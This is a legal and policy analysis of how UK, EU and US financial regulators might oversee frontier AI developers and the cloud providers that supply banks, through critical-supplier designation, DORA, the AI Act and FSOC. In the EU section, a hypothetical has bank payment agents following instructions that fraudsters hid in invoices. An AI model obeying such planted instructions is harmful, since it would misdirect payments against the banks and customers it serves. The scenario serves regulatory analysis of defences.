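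On 10 July the Treasury announced its first four designations, which took effect three days later. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists them as Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Oracle Corporation UK Limited. HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026) reports that the Treasury told the committee these were the largest cloud providers to the UK financial sector.

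The Treasury added five companies on 17 November: BlackRock Financial Management, Bloomberg, Bottomline Technologies, Broadridge Financial Solutions and Form3 UK (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The regime already extends beyond cloud computing to services such as BlackRock's investment management platform, Aladdin, and Form3's payments technology.

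The Treasury has therefore done what the committee asked for on cloud providers but not on AI developers. Some of the designated companies belong to groups that also build AI models, but the Treasury did not designate them for that work. There was a good case for starting with cloud computing. A major cloud outage disrupted many financial firms in October 2025, whereas nobody has yet shown that losing one AI model would be as disruptive.

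The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the July decisions and added that "there may come a time" when the government would have to consider designating particular AI companies. Her statement was softer than the committee's demand in January, which had a deadline.

The Treasury intends to designate only a small number of suppliers. The EU initially designated 19 under its own regime. The UK regulators are seeking views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of oversight, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

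The day after the first designations took effect, the Treasury Committee questioned Bank of England officials about what oversight would involve (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Bobby Dean MP raised the role of AI and large technology companies, and the worry that they are secretive about their technology. He asked Nathanaël Benjamin, the Bank's executive director for financial stability strategy and risk, "How much do you get to look inside their black boxes".

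Benjamin replied that oversight was only beginning and that colleagues at the PRA would carry it out. He had no concerns about the four designated companies, which had been very open in earlier discussions. Dean then asked whether the Bank had the expertise to hold such companies to account, and Benjamin pointed to the PRA's specialists in operational resilience.

This exchange is weak evidence that regulators can look inside an AI model. Benjamin's reassurance covered four cloud companies and was based on conversations from before the regime applied to them. He said nothing specific about access to models, or about developers outside the regime. The regulators can now demand documents from the four companies rather than rely on their goodwill, but only documents they reasonably need for this regime.

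### AI models sold through a designated cloud company

Google and Microsoft sell both cloud computing and access to AI models, often to the same customers. Suppose a British bank runs its payment agent on Google's Gemini, with access bought from Google Cloud EMEA, one of the designated companies. Whether the regulators can oversee that arrangement depends on what counts as a critical service.

Regulators oversee only the resilience of services that designated companies provide to UK financial firms, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Designation does not make Google Cloud a regulated financial firm, and the Treasury says the group's wider operations are outside the regime. The July announcements name the companies but not the services.

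If the critical service is only data storage and computing, the regulators can ask whether Google's data centres will keep running, but they have little basis for asking about Gemini. If access to Gemini is also listed as a critical service, the rules on changes and incidents could be very useful to the bank. The regulators could expect Google Cloud to test a new version before switching customers to it, warn banks in good time and report a flaw that makes the model misdirect payments. Many banks would struggle to negotiate all of these terms in a contract.

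The regulators could add access to Gemini later without a new designation, because they can change the list of material services. This is probably the easiest way to extend the UK regime to frontier models. The regime would still cover only the supply of the model to financial firms, not its training or its release to other customers.

Because Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, belongs to the same group as Google Cloud EMEA, regulators can demand information from it directly. If a payments service that uses Gemini were on the list, they could reasonably ask for evidence of how Gemini behaves when it handles payments. Like American examiners, they would have a much weaker claim to safety tests unrelated to that service.

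Microsoft's position differs when it sells models built by OpenAI, a separate company. If access to those models were a critical service, OpenAI would be an essential part of Microsoft's supply chain, and Microsoft would have to manage the risk of depending on it. Microsoft might ask OpenAI for more notice of changes or more test results, but OpenAI would have to provide them only if its contract with Microsoft required it. The regulators could not generally use their power over Microsoft's corporate group to demand documents from OpenAI.

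The power to give directions could go further than official statements suggest. The power to make rules covers only duties connected with services to financial firms, but Parliament did not repeat that restriction for directions. A regulator could argue that it may order Google Cloud to stop offering a dangerous model to any customer, if this would protect financial stability. Google would answer that the whole chapter concerns services to the financial sector, as the Treasury and the regulators have said. Google probably has the better argument. Even if it lost, the order would bind only the designated company, so another company in the group could still release the model elsewhere.

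### Applying the test to a standalone developer

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a designated cloud subsidiary, so the regulators could oversee either company directly only if the Treasury designated it. Section 312L sets no minimum market share or number of customers for designation. Three hypothetical cases illustrate what would matter to that decision.

- Thirty banks use one developer's model to summarise documents. It fails for a day, and their staff have to read the documents themselves. Many firms use the service, but little that is essential depends on it, so the developer would almost certainly fail the test.
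- Four of the six largest banks use the model to release payments, but each can switch to another developer's model within an hour. An outage would be unpleasant but probably manageable.
- The same four banks use the model to release payments, and none can switch or return to manual approval for several days. Millions of people might not get their wages, and companies might miss payments to one another. The Treasury could very reasonably find that this threatens stability or confidence.

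Concentration is therefore enough only if the service also supports something essential and the banks cannot replace it before serious harm occurs. Ease of replacement affects whether a failure could threaten the system, and Morrison Foerster expect regulators to consider it, although the Act does not list it as a separate factor.

The case for designating a supplier is weaker when the banks that use it are well prepared for its failure. A bank that keeps a second model ready is less exposed if the first one fails, but it can switch only after it notices the problem. If an update makes the payment agent send a small share of payments to the wrong accounts, several banks might pass on the errors for days, which could be worse than an outage.

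Models that banks buy through cloud companies pose the same problem here as they do under the Bank Service Company Act. The Treasury can designate only a company that provides services to financial firms, and if a bank got Claude from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic might count only as Amazon's supplier. If most banks bought models this way, the regulators might do better to treat access to the models as one of Amazon's critical services.

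There is little public evidence of how much banks depend on each developer. A Bank of England and FCA survey found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). This suggests that firms no longer use AI from outside suppliers only for minor office tasks. But third-party AI includes more than frontier models, and the percentage does not show how many systems would fail together if one developer's service stopped.

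New reporting rules will soon give the regulators better information. From 18 March 2027, the firms covered must keep registers of their important suppliers and submit them every year. The FCA plans to use the registers to help decide which companies to recommend to the Treasury. Designation usually takes six months, so if the regulators waited for this data, the Treasury would designate its first developer in about September 2027 at the earliest.

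Bailey told the committee in July that frontier models have a shelf life of only two or three months, so a developer could release several new ones while the Treasury considered whether to designate it. A designation would still apply after a change of model, because it covers the company. But banks may move their work to another developer before the Treasury decides, leaving it with outdated evidence.

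The Treasury's caution is defensible while the third case remains hypothetical. The committee's worry is also reasonable, since banks could become dependent on a model before the Treasury can finish the designation process. The Treasury could shorten the delay by gathering evidence on the largest developers now, without committing to designate them.

### Models in the hands of attackers

In April, officials were alarmed that attackers would use a frontier model to break into banks. That danger does not satisfy section 312L, which requires the Treasury to find that a failure or disruption in *the supplier's services to financial firms* could threaten the financial system. When an attacker uses a model to shut down a bank, the model has worked as the attacker wanted, and the developer's service to its banking customers may not have been interrupted.

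A developer with no financial customers could not qualify as a critical supplier, however dangerous its model. A developer that only publishes weights for others to download probably could not qualify either, because it provides no continuing service that could fail.

The regime can still limit the damage from such attacks. In July the FPC said that recent advances in frontier AI made it more important to put the regime into operation. If attackers use AI to find flaws in a cloud platform that hundreds of financial firms share, the regulators can now press the cloud company to fix them quickly and rehearse its recovery. They could not do this with every software company whose products banks use, because the Treasury wants to designate only a few suppliers.

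If the Treasury designated a developer because banks depend on it, regulators might also be able to give that developer a direction about cyberattacks. The Treasury can designate American entities, as it did in November with BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. and Bloomberg L.P., so it need not choose a regional sales subsidiary. If it designated the company that trains the model, the Bank of England could try ordering that company to warn UK banks before releasing a version with much stronger hacking abilities. The tribunal would be far more likely to overturn an order to delay the release worldwide, because the regulators say their oversight concerns only the resilience of services to UK financial firms.

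The government has sought broader powers outside financial regulation. In October it proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and require them to test their models, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

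## European Union powers: the resilience act and the AI Act

EU law covers more of a frontier developer's business than the financial laws of Britain or the United States do. Financial authorities enforce the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which concerns the technology services that banks buy. The AI Act covers the models themselves, including how developers test them and guard them against theft and, in the last resort, whether they may sell them in Europe. But only the European Commission enforces that part of the AI Act, so the ECB cannot use it, even when it sees a risk to banks.

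### Contract terms that a bank must obtain

The European Union adopted DORA in December 2022, and it has applied since 17 January 2025. American agencies suggest that banks consider asking suppliers for certain rights, but Article 30 of DORA makes banks obtain them. Every contract for technology services has to state where the supplier will process the data. It must also oblige the supplier to help during an incident, return the data if it goes out of business, and cooperate with the bank's supervisors. If the service supports a critical or important function, as the payment agent surely would, the contract needs further terms:

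- measurable performance targets
- notice of anything that might seriously affect the supplier's ability to meet those targets
- contingency plans that the supplier tests, and its cooperation when the bank hires experts to attack its own systems
- a right for the bank and its supervisor to inspect and audit the supplier
- a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the bank moves elsewhere

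DORA clearly covers a model that a bank rents, because the law applies to digital services that a company provides on a continuing basis. It probably does not cover open weights that a bank downloads, since the developer provides nothing after the download.

The duty binds the bank, so a developer that refuses an audit clause breaks no law. But EU banks then cannot lawfully rent its model for anything critical. They can cite this in negotiations, which gives them a stronger bargaining position than American banks have. Under Article 50, each country sets its own penalties for banks that ignore the duty, and DLA Piper (2025) found that the maximum amounts differ considerably.

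The notice clause leaves much the same gap as OpenAI's standard terms. The developer might not have to warn the bank about a new version that handles payments differently, unless the contract sets an accuracy target or has a separate clause on new versions.

### Designating a critical provider

DORA also lets financial authorities oversee some suppliers directly. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which coordinate national supervisors of banks, insurers and markets, can designate a company as a critical ICT third-party provider (CTPP), where ICT means information and communication technology. Article 31 tells them to consider four things:

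- how badly a large failure at the company would disrupt financial services
- how important the firms that depend on it are
- how far those firms rely on it for critical or important functions, directly or through subcontractors
- how hard it would be to replace

The words about subcontractors would let the ESAs count banks' dependence on a model bought through a cloud platform. They could count dependence on Claude when assessing Anthropic, for example, even if most banks got the model from Amazon Web Services. This would be harder under the British test, which depends on a supplier's services to financial firms. The ESAs must also assess a corporate group's services as a whole, so they could combine banks' use of Google's cloud and Gemini.

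The authorities find these dependencies in the registers of technology contracts that financial firms have to keep, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) cautions that some institutions do not have to keep a register, and that the registers might miss suppliers further down the chain. For example, a bank might record its contract with a software company without knowing whose model the software runs on.

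The ESAs published their first list, of 19 companies, on 18 November 2025. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them, and PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* names Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) sorts the companies into cloud providers, data centres, network operators and suppliers of specialised financial technology. Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were not on the list.

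The ESAs have to update the list every year. They notify a company of their assessment and give it six weeks to respond. Oversight starts within a month of designation. A company can also volunteer for designation, and the ESAs must then decide within six months. A developer might volunteer to reassure banks, though it would have to pay for its own oversight.

A company based outside the EU must set up a subsidiary in the EU within 12 months of being designated, or EU financial firms must stop using its services. The subsidiary gives the authorities a company in the EU that they can question.

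### What the lead overseer can enforce

One of the three ESAs becomes the company's lead overseer. It can compel the company to answer questions and admit inspectors, but not to change anything.

| Measure | Where in DORA | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request for information | Article 37 | No penalty, but a voluntary answer must not mislead |
| Formal decision demanding information | Article 37 | Daily penalty |
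| Investigation, including summoning company representatives | Article 38 | Daily penalty |
| Inspection of premises | Article 39 | Daily penalty, and supervisors may make banks end their contracts |
| Report on what the company did about a recommendation | Article 35(1)(c) | Daily penalty |
| Recommendation to change its security, terms or subcontracting | Article 35(1)(d) | The company must explain itself, and supervisors can act against its customers |

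The daily penalty can reach 1% of the company's average daily worldwide turnover and can run for up to six months. The overseer must first give the company at least 30 days to comply. A developer with annual turnover of €36.5 billion takes in €100 million on an average day, so it would face up to €1 million a day. Over six months that comes to about €180 million, or half a percent of annual turnover, which a large developer could afford but would still notice.

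Recommendations work through the banks. Suppose the overseer wants a cloud company to keep old versions of a model running for six months so that banks can test the new one. Under Article 42, the process runs as follows:

1. The company has 60 days to say that it will comply or to explain why not.
2. If it does not answer, or its explanation is inadequate, the overseer normally names it in public and describes the failing.
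3. The banks' supervisors tell them about the risk, and the banks must take it into account.
4. If a bank does not deal with the risk, its supervisor warns it that an order may follow within 60 days.
5. As a last resort, the supervisor orders the bank to suspend some or all of its use of the service, or to end the contract.

The overseer also has up to three months after an inspection to issue recommendations, so the whole process could easily take seven months. Banks then get time to move their work. By then the developer may have replaced the model, though this matters less if the complaint concerns a lasting practice, such as how much notice it gives.

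A suspension across the whole EU banking sector would hurt a supplier far more than the daily penalty. But before ordering one, supervisors must consider whether it would disrupt the bank, so they face the same difficulty as British regulators who want to ban a critical supplier. A partial suspension, such as one that stops the payment agent but not the office assistant, seems much more likely.

How far this oversight could extend into a developer is debatable. Article 33 directs the overseer to the risks that a company's technology poses to financial firms. Article 39 extends inspections to systems "used for, or contributing to" the services they buy. An overseer could argue that the computers on which a developer trains and tests its model contribute to the service. The wording leaves more room for that argument than the Bank Service Company Act gives examiners. But an overseer would probably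 exceed its powers if it recommended delaying a model's release to every customer, as it would in Britain. It must also let the company explain how a recommendation would affect its other customers.

The overseer is also limited because most frontier developers are American. Article 36 allows an inspection outside the EU only if the company consents and the foreign authority does not object. Otherwise, the overseer has to work from the documents it can get.

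So far the overseers have treated frontier AI mainly as something that could be used against the companies they oversee. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (31 July 2026) reports that the overseers had questioned relevant critical providers about the new risks and their defences. They plan to cover AI-related threats in their 2027 examinations, which should show whether a cloud company can withstand an attacker who uses a frontier model but are less likely to show whether the model is safe to sell.

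### What the AI Act leaves to financial supervisors

The AI Act distinguishes an AI *system*, such as a finished tool for scoring borrowers, from the general-purpose *model* it may be built on. Financial supervisors have a role only in the rules on systems.

The Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. In finance, these are tools that assess individuals' creditworthiness or that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The makers of these tools must manage risks, check the data, keep logs and allow for human oversight, while banks that use them have lighter duties. The high-risk list includes tools that could unfairly turn down a borrower because legislators drew it up to protect people's safety and rights. It does not include the payment agent, even though the agent could halt payments at several banks.

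Under Article 74(6) of the AI Act, the national financial supervisor normally polices high-risk AI systems that financial firms supply or use. It can demand documents, order the firm to correct a system, or have the system withdrawn. KPMG's *Setting the ground rules* (2024) explained that countries may instead give the job to another body, such as their AI agency. The *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026) stated that assessing systems, finding breaches and enforcing the Act are not among the ECB's supervisory tasks.

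National supervisors will also have to wait. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because standards and national authorities were not ready. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses that the delay covers. For high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

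The same regulation gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most systems that a developer builds on its own model. If OpenAI sold banks a credit-scoring tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, while national authorities would supervise how each bank used the tool. If a bank built the tool itself on OpenAI's model, its national authority would supervise the bank as both its builder and its user.

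### What the AI Office can do about a model

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission, acting through the AI Office, exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation and tell companies that build on a model what it can and cannot do, with exceptions for open models.

Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

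The AI Office can demand documents from a developer under Article 91 and evaluate its model under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93 the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that does not comply with such a request.

| Subject | Who enforces the rules | Highest penalty | Applies from |
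|---|---|---|---|
| Critical suppliers to financial firms (DORA) | Lead overseer | 1% of average daily turnover for each day, for six months | January 2025, with the first designations in November 2025 |
| High-risk systems at financial firms (AI Act) | National financial supervisor, unless the country chooses another body | €15 million or 3% of annual turnover (Article 99) | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems a developer builds on its own model (AI Act) | AI Office, with some exceptions | For most breaches, the same fine, plus daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover (Article 75c) | 2 December 2027 for the high-risk duties |
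| General-purpose models (AI Act) | Commission, through the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of annual turnover (Article 101) | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

For a large company, the higher of the two amounts applies. The developer with turnover of €36.5 billion could be fined about €1.1 billion under Article 101, six times its maximum fine under DORA. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

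Because of the delay, no supervisor can yet fine a bank for breaking the high-risk rules on credit scoring, although the Commission can already fine a frontier developer over its model.

### A flaw that many banks share

Suppose ECB examiners find that payment agents at eight large banks sometimes follow instructions that fraudsters have hidden in invoices. All eight agents run on the same model. Five of the banks rent it from a designated cloud company, and three rent it directly from the developer, which the ESAs have not designated.

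**The ECB can give orders to banks.** Under the 2013 regulation that gave it supervisory powers, it can make a bank reduce the risk in its products and systems or restrict its operations. It could require all eight to return to human approval of payments within days. The ECB also relied on its authority over banks in July. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026), the chair of its supervisory board, told the chief executives of the largest euro area banks to submit plans by 31 October for dealing with AI-enabled attacks. She reminded them that they are "fully accountable" for risks from technology services they outsource.

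The ECB may also be able to demand information from the developer. Article 10 of the 2013 regulation covers companies to which banks have outsourced functions, and renting a model that releases payments arguably counts as outsourcing. The ECB could then ask for records of the flaw, but it could not order the developer to fix it.

The ECB can ask the lead overseer to question the cloud company, and ECB staff can join the examination team. Article 37 of DORA covers information about the company's subcontractors. The overseer could recommend that the company warn banks and filter out suspicious instructions, but it could not question the developer under DORA without first designating the developer.

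The ECB can also approach the AI Office but cannot require it to act. In its March opinion, the ECB said that it may share confidential findings only where EU law explicitly allows, and that the AI Act does not allow it to share them with the national authorities that enforce the Act. It asked for a change to Article 74 to permit this, but the legislators did not change the article when they adopted the omnibus in July. The same secrecy rules presumably restrict what the ECB can tell the AI Office about particular banks, though it could describe the flaw in general terms.

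Complaints from the eight banks themselves may be a better route. Under Article 89 of the AI Act, a company that builds its own system on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office, and the ECB could encourage the banks to do so.

The AI Office could demand the developer's test results and run its own tests, but it would need a legal ground to require a fix. The most promising ground is the developer's duty to tell companies that build on the model about its limitations. If the developer knew that its model followed hidden instructions and didn't tell them, it probably broke that duty.

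Systemic risk is a less certain ground. In the AI Act, the term means large-scale harm that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, which differs from its meaning in central banking. The developer could argue that being fooled by an invoice is an ordinary product defect that weaker models share. The AI Office could answer that the defect can spread through every bank that uses the model. Neither argument is obviously right, and banks would be approving payments by hand while the dispute continued.

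The AI Office would have a much stronger case if the concern were that a model could help attackers break into banks, as officials feared in April. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to assess the risk of cyber offence. The Act therefore bears directly on a danger that DORA addresses only by making banks and their suppliers harder to attack. But the ECB would have no formal role. The Act's duties also depend on a model's connection to the EU market, so they might not apply to a developer that offered a dangerous model only to selected American companies.

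### Too many supervisors for one credit model

Banks' main complaint about this division of work concerns credit scoring. Soon after the EU agreed the AI Act, policy insiders warned of a supervisory "turf war" in *Europe’s new AI Act threatens supervisory ‘chaos’ for banks*, because the ECB already oversaw banks' AI when it supervised their models. KPMG also thought that authorities with different cultures and expertise might make contradictory demands about the same model.

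The AI Act folds many of its duties into existing supervision. A bank that meets certain requirements of financial law, such as those on internal governance, counts as meeting the matching requirements of the Act. The European Banking Authority compared the two sets of rules and found no structural conflict, according to Vixio's *No Structural Conflict Between EU’s AI Act And Existing Regulation, EBA Concludes*. The authority still planned further work in 2026 and 2027 on a common approach among supervisors.

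The ECB welcomes the principle, which spares banks from reporting the same thing twice, but its opinion also shows a weakness in the reply. To calculate how much capital they need, large banks estimate how likely borrowers are to default. Banking law requires them to use those estimates in lending decisions too. The AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk but not the capital calculation, even though the two may share most of a model.

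Suppose such a model uses a borrower's postcode. The AI Act authority might tell the bank to remove it because using it disadvantages an ethnic minority, while the ECB might object that default estimates become less accurate without it. The two authorities would probably review the model at different times. The ECB accepts that even good information sharing would not eliminate such conflicts.

It also points out that banking supervisors generally "will not or cannot" check for breaches of the AI Act. If a bank counts as compliant because it follows banking law, and the banking supervisor is not looking for unfair treatment of borrowers, a breach could go unnoticed. That seems a more serious problem than duplicate paperwork. The ECB's wish to exclude simple, well-understood statistical formulas from the high-risk category would reduce the paperwork but would not help supervisors notice breaches.

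The complaint is much weaker for frontier models, where only the Commission enforces the AI Act. For these models, the problem is that bank supervisors, who know the banks, and the Commission, which can act on the model, may struggle to share information with each other.

### The European Systemic Risk Board's warning

The ESRB, whose advice is not binding, raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). On 7 July it published a warning about the cyber capabilities of frontier models, *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026). The ESRB expects malicious actors eventually to get comparable models through leaks, theft, open access or their own development, and concludes that no fully effective framework exists to contain the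 risk.

In its warning, the ESRB calls for a coordinated response that includes AI developers, but its practical requests are mostly for financial authorities. It asks them to include the threat in their testing and their supervision under DORA, and to ensure that banks' boards have plans and money for it. It says less about developers. Its accompanying note only calls enforcement of the AI Act one of several "possible avenues" for some of its concerns, and does not specify which of the Commission's powers the ESRB wants used.

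According to the ESRB's note, the developers first gave their most capable cyber models mainly to American institutions and later included some in the EU. Anthropic then revoked access to its latest models, citing US export controls. The ESRB wants the EU and its member states to have adequate access to new models, and warns that giving access only to some institutions or countries would fragment the EU's financial market.

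That wish is hard to reconcile with the Commission's strongest power, which is to make a developer withdraw a model from Europe. European banks would then lose a tool for finding their own flaws, while an attacker elsewhere could keep using it against them. Banks would probably gain more if the AI Office used its other powers to insist on thorough tests and better safeguards while the developer still controlled who could use the model.

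## Whether a developer could be designated systemically important in the United States

Under section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) can place a "nonbank financial company" under Federal Reserve supervision if the company could threaten financial stability. Congress wrote this power for companies that are themselves financial, such as large insurers, whereas British and EU authorities can designate a supplier because financial firms depend on it.

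In November 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other critics warned that Anthropic's upcoming public share sale would bring systemic risks to the global financial system, according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat* (2026). Even if they are right, FSOC could designate Anthropic only if it also counted as a financial company, and a frontier developer's revenue falls far short of that test.

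### How FSOC designates a company

Under Title 12 of the U.S. Code, FSOC has ten voting members: the Treasury Secretary, who chairs it, the heads of eight federal financial agencies, and an independent insurance expert. A designation needs the votes of at least two-thirds of the members then serving, or seven when no seat is vacant. The Secretary must be one of them, so Bessent could block any designation alone.

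The members must find that at least one of two things could threaten US financial stability:

- the company's "material financial distress", which FSOC proposes to define as imminent danger of insolvency or default
- the nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of its activities, even if the company is healthy

The second ground is very broad and, unlike the British test, does not depend on a failure in a supplier's services. FSOC could therefore at least argue that releasing a model useful to attackers is an activity whose nature threatens financial stability.

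FSOC must give the company its reasons and a chance to contest them at a hearing. After a final decision, the company has 30 days to sue in a federal district court, which can cancel the designation if it was arbitrary and capricious. Judges usually defer to agencies under that standard, but FSOC lost the only case that reached judgment. In 2016 a judge cancelled MetLife's 2014 designation, partly because FSOC had not assessed how likely the insurer was to get into financial trouble or what the designation would cost it. FSOC had also designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential Financial in 2013. It released all three between 2016 and 2018 and has not designated another company since.

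The Federal Reserve can examine a designated company, set standards for its capital, liquidity and risk management, and enforce them with orders and fines, much as it does with companies that own banks. Under section 121 of the Act, if a designated company poses a "grave threat" to financial stability, the Federal Reserve can also restrict its products or make it end an activity, with the support of two-thirds of FSOC. For a frontier developer, that could plausibly mean withdrawing a model. No other power of US financial regulators applies so directly to the model itself, which is why the definition of a financial company matters so much.

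### The 85% test

A company is a nonbank financial company only if it is "predominantly engaged in financial activities". This means that either at least 85% of its annual gross revenue or at least 85% of its assets, including those of its subsidiaries, must be financial. Under the Federal Reserve's rule, in eCFR's *Definitions Relating to Title I of the Dodd-Frank Act (Regulation PP)* (2013), the threshold can be met in either of the company's last two financial years.

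Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $40 billion. Banks, insurers and other financial firms pay it $8 billion, of which $2 billion is for payment agents and other work on account records. The other $32 billion comes from software companies, hospitals, governments and individual subscribers. Of that, $4 billion is for processing the accounts of companies outside finance.

| What FSOC counts as financial | Financial revenue | Share of total |
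|---|---|---|
| Only the work on banks' payments and account records | $2 billion | 5% |
| Everything that financial firms buy | $8 billion | 20% |
| Everything that financial firms buy, plus other companies' accounts | $12 billion | 30% |
| What the test requires | $34 billion | 85% |

The developer fails by a wide margin on every reading. If its other sales stayed at $32 billion, its sales to financial firms would have to rise to about $181 billion, nearly 23 times their present level, to make up 85% of the total.

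The table's second row also overstates FSOC's case, because the test depends on what the company does, not on who pays for it. Selling an office assistant to a bank is not a financial activity. FSOC has a better argument for data processing, because Dodd-Frank takes its list of financial activities from the law on companies that own banks, and that list has long included processing financial, banking or economic data. The payment agent processes such data, so the $2 billion probably counts, and the $4 billion for other companies' accounts might too.

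Some of the other entries are broad. Management consulting for a bank counts as financial whatever the subject, so fees for helping a bank install a model might count. Preparing tax returns and giving financial advice also count. A chatbot does both, but its subscribers also use it to plan holidays and write code, and nobody could say with confidence how much of a monthly fee is for tax help. Even with generous assumptions about all of this, FSOC would not get near 85%.

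The asset test is less predictable. The Federal Reserve excludes cash and goodwill but counts cash equivalents, such as Treasury bills about to mature, as financial assets. It also treats customers' unpaid bills as lending unless the company shows otherwise. If the developer has $25 billion in cash equivalents, $5 billion in unpaid customer bills and $70 billion in computers, buildings and other property, 30% of its assets are financial, so it fails this test too.

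Suppose a developer rents its computers and has just raised a large sum by selling shares. At the end of the year it holds $60 billion in cash equivalents, $3 billion in unpaid customer bills and $5 billion in other property. Its financial assets are $63 billion out of $68 billion, or 93%. Even if it shows that the unpaid bills are not loans, the share is still 88%. Read literally, the rule makes this developer a nonbank financial company, although it may not sell any financial services.

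This is a gap in the usual argument that developers are out of FSOC's reach, but FSOC could not easily use it. FSOC would still have to show a threat to financial stability, and a company that qualifies only because it has so much money is an odd candidate for capital and liquidity rules. The developer could also avoid qualifying by keeping the money in ordinary bank deposits, which count as cash, or by spending it on computers. It would have to do so before its financial year ends, because qualifying at one year-end counts for two years.

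A developer could also create a financial company by accident if it put its payment agents into a separate subsidiary that sold nothing else, because the subsidiary might pass the revenue test by itself. FSOC can designate a subsidiary without its parent. If it did, the Federal Reserve would supervise the subsidiary while the parent went on training and releasing models. FSOC can also act against companies that organise themselves to evade the law, but a developer that sells the same model to everyone isn't doing that.

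Regulators cannot fix the definition by themselves, because the 85% threshold is in the statute. Congress did tell the Federal Reserve to write the detailed rules, which gives it a stronger position in court than the banking agencies have when they interpret the Bank Service Company Act. The Federal Reserve could try to add general AI services to the list of financial activities, but a court would probably not accept that helping a hospital write letters is a financial activity.

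### FSOC's other tools

FSOC has several powers that do not depend on the 85% test. It has used most of them very little.

| Tool | Who must respond | Possible use for AI | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designate a payment or clearing utility | The utility | Stricter standards for a system that relies on a model | Eight utilities, all in 2012 |
| Designate a payment or clearing activity | Financial institutions that carry it out | Standards for AI agents that release payments | None |
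| Recommend stricter standards to a regulator | The regulator, which can decline | Backup arrangements for banks' AI agents | One proposal, in 2012, which FSOC never made final |
| Recommend legislation | Congress, which can ignore it | Authority over developers | Regularly, in annual reports |

FSOC can designate payment and clearing utilities, the systems through which financial institutions transfer money or settle trades with one another. One of the eight it has designated runs CHIPS, a network for large payments between banks. To qualify, a developer would have to run a network on which many banks' agents settled with each other, which is a different business from selling models. Supplying an agent that releases payments for a single bank would not be enough.

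Regulators can more easily oversee a developer that supplies a designated utility. If an outside company performs a service that is integral to the utility's operation, the utility's regulator can examine that service as if the utility performed it itself. If a clearing house used a developer's model to calculate how much collateral its members owe, for example, the regulator could examine the developer's part in that calculation without the dispute over clerical work that arises under the Bank Service Company Act. As under that Act, the regulator's authority would cover only the service.

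Designation would add little protection against the threat to payment networks that Mueller reported, because those networks belong to the Federal Reserve, which can already strengthen them without FSOC's help.

FSOC could designate a payment activity rather than a company, and using AI agents to release payments might qualify if enough banks relied on it. Regulators could then set standards for how financial institutions do this, such as a limit on how much an agent can pay without human approval.

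The definition of a financial institution that applies here may help FSOC, because it includes any company "engaged in" financial activities, even if they make up less than 85% of its business. A developer whose computers process banks' payments could arguably fall within it. The developer would respond that the bank makes the payment and that the developer only supplies software. No court has had to decide the question, because FSOC has never designated an activity. If FSOC won, the standards would cover the handling of payments but not the model's other uses.

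Section 120 lets FSOC recommend that an agency apply stricter standards to a financial activity. The agency must adopt those standards, adopt others that FSOC finds acceptable, or explain in writing within 90 days why it will not. In 2012 FSOC proposed recommendations to the SEC on money market funds, which invest in short-term debt and which many people treat like bank accounts. The SEC eventually wrote its own rules, and FSOC never issued a final recommendation.

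This tool suits some AI risks rather well. The OCC and FDIC have narrowed their powers to focus on harm to individual banks, but FSOC's job is to look at the whole system. It could recommend that banking agencies make banks keep a second model ready for critical payments, or that the SEC examine whether investment firms' trading models all react to a shock the same way. The agencies would apply these standards to the firms they regulate, but not to developers.

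FSOC can recommend legislation to Congress when a risky financial activity has no primary regulator, and it can make broader recommendations in its annual report. This is FSOC's most direct way to deal with developers, since it could ask Congress to remove the 85% test for them or create a separate regulator. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the administration has considered an independent body to vet models.

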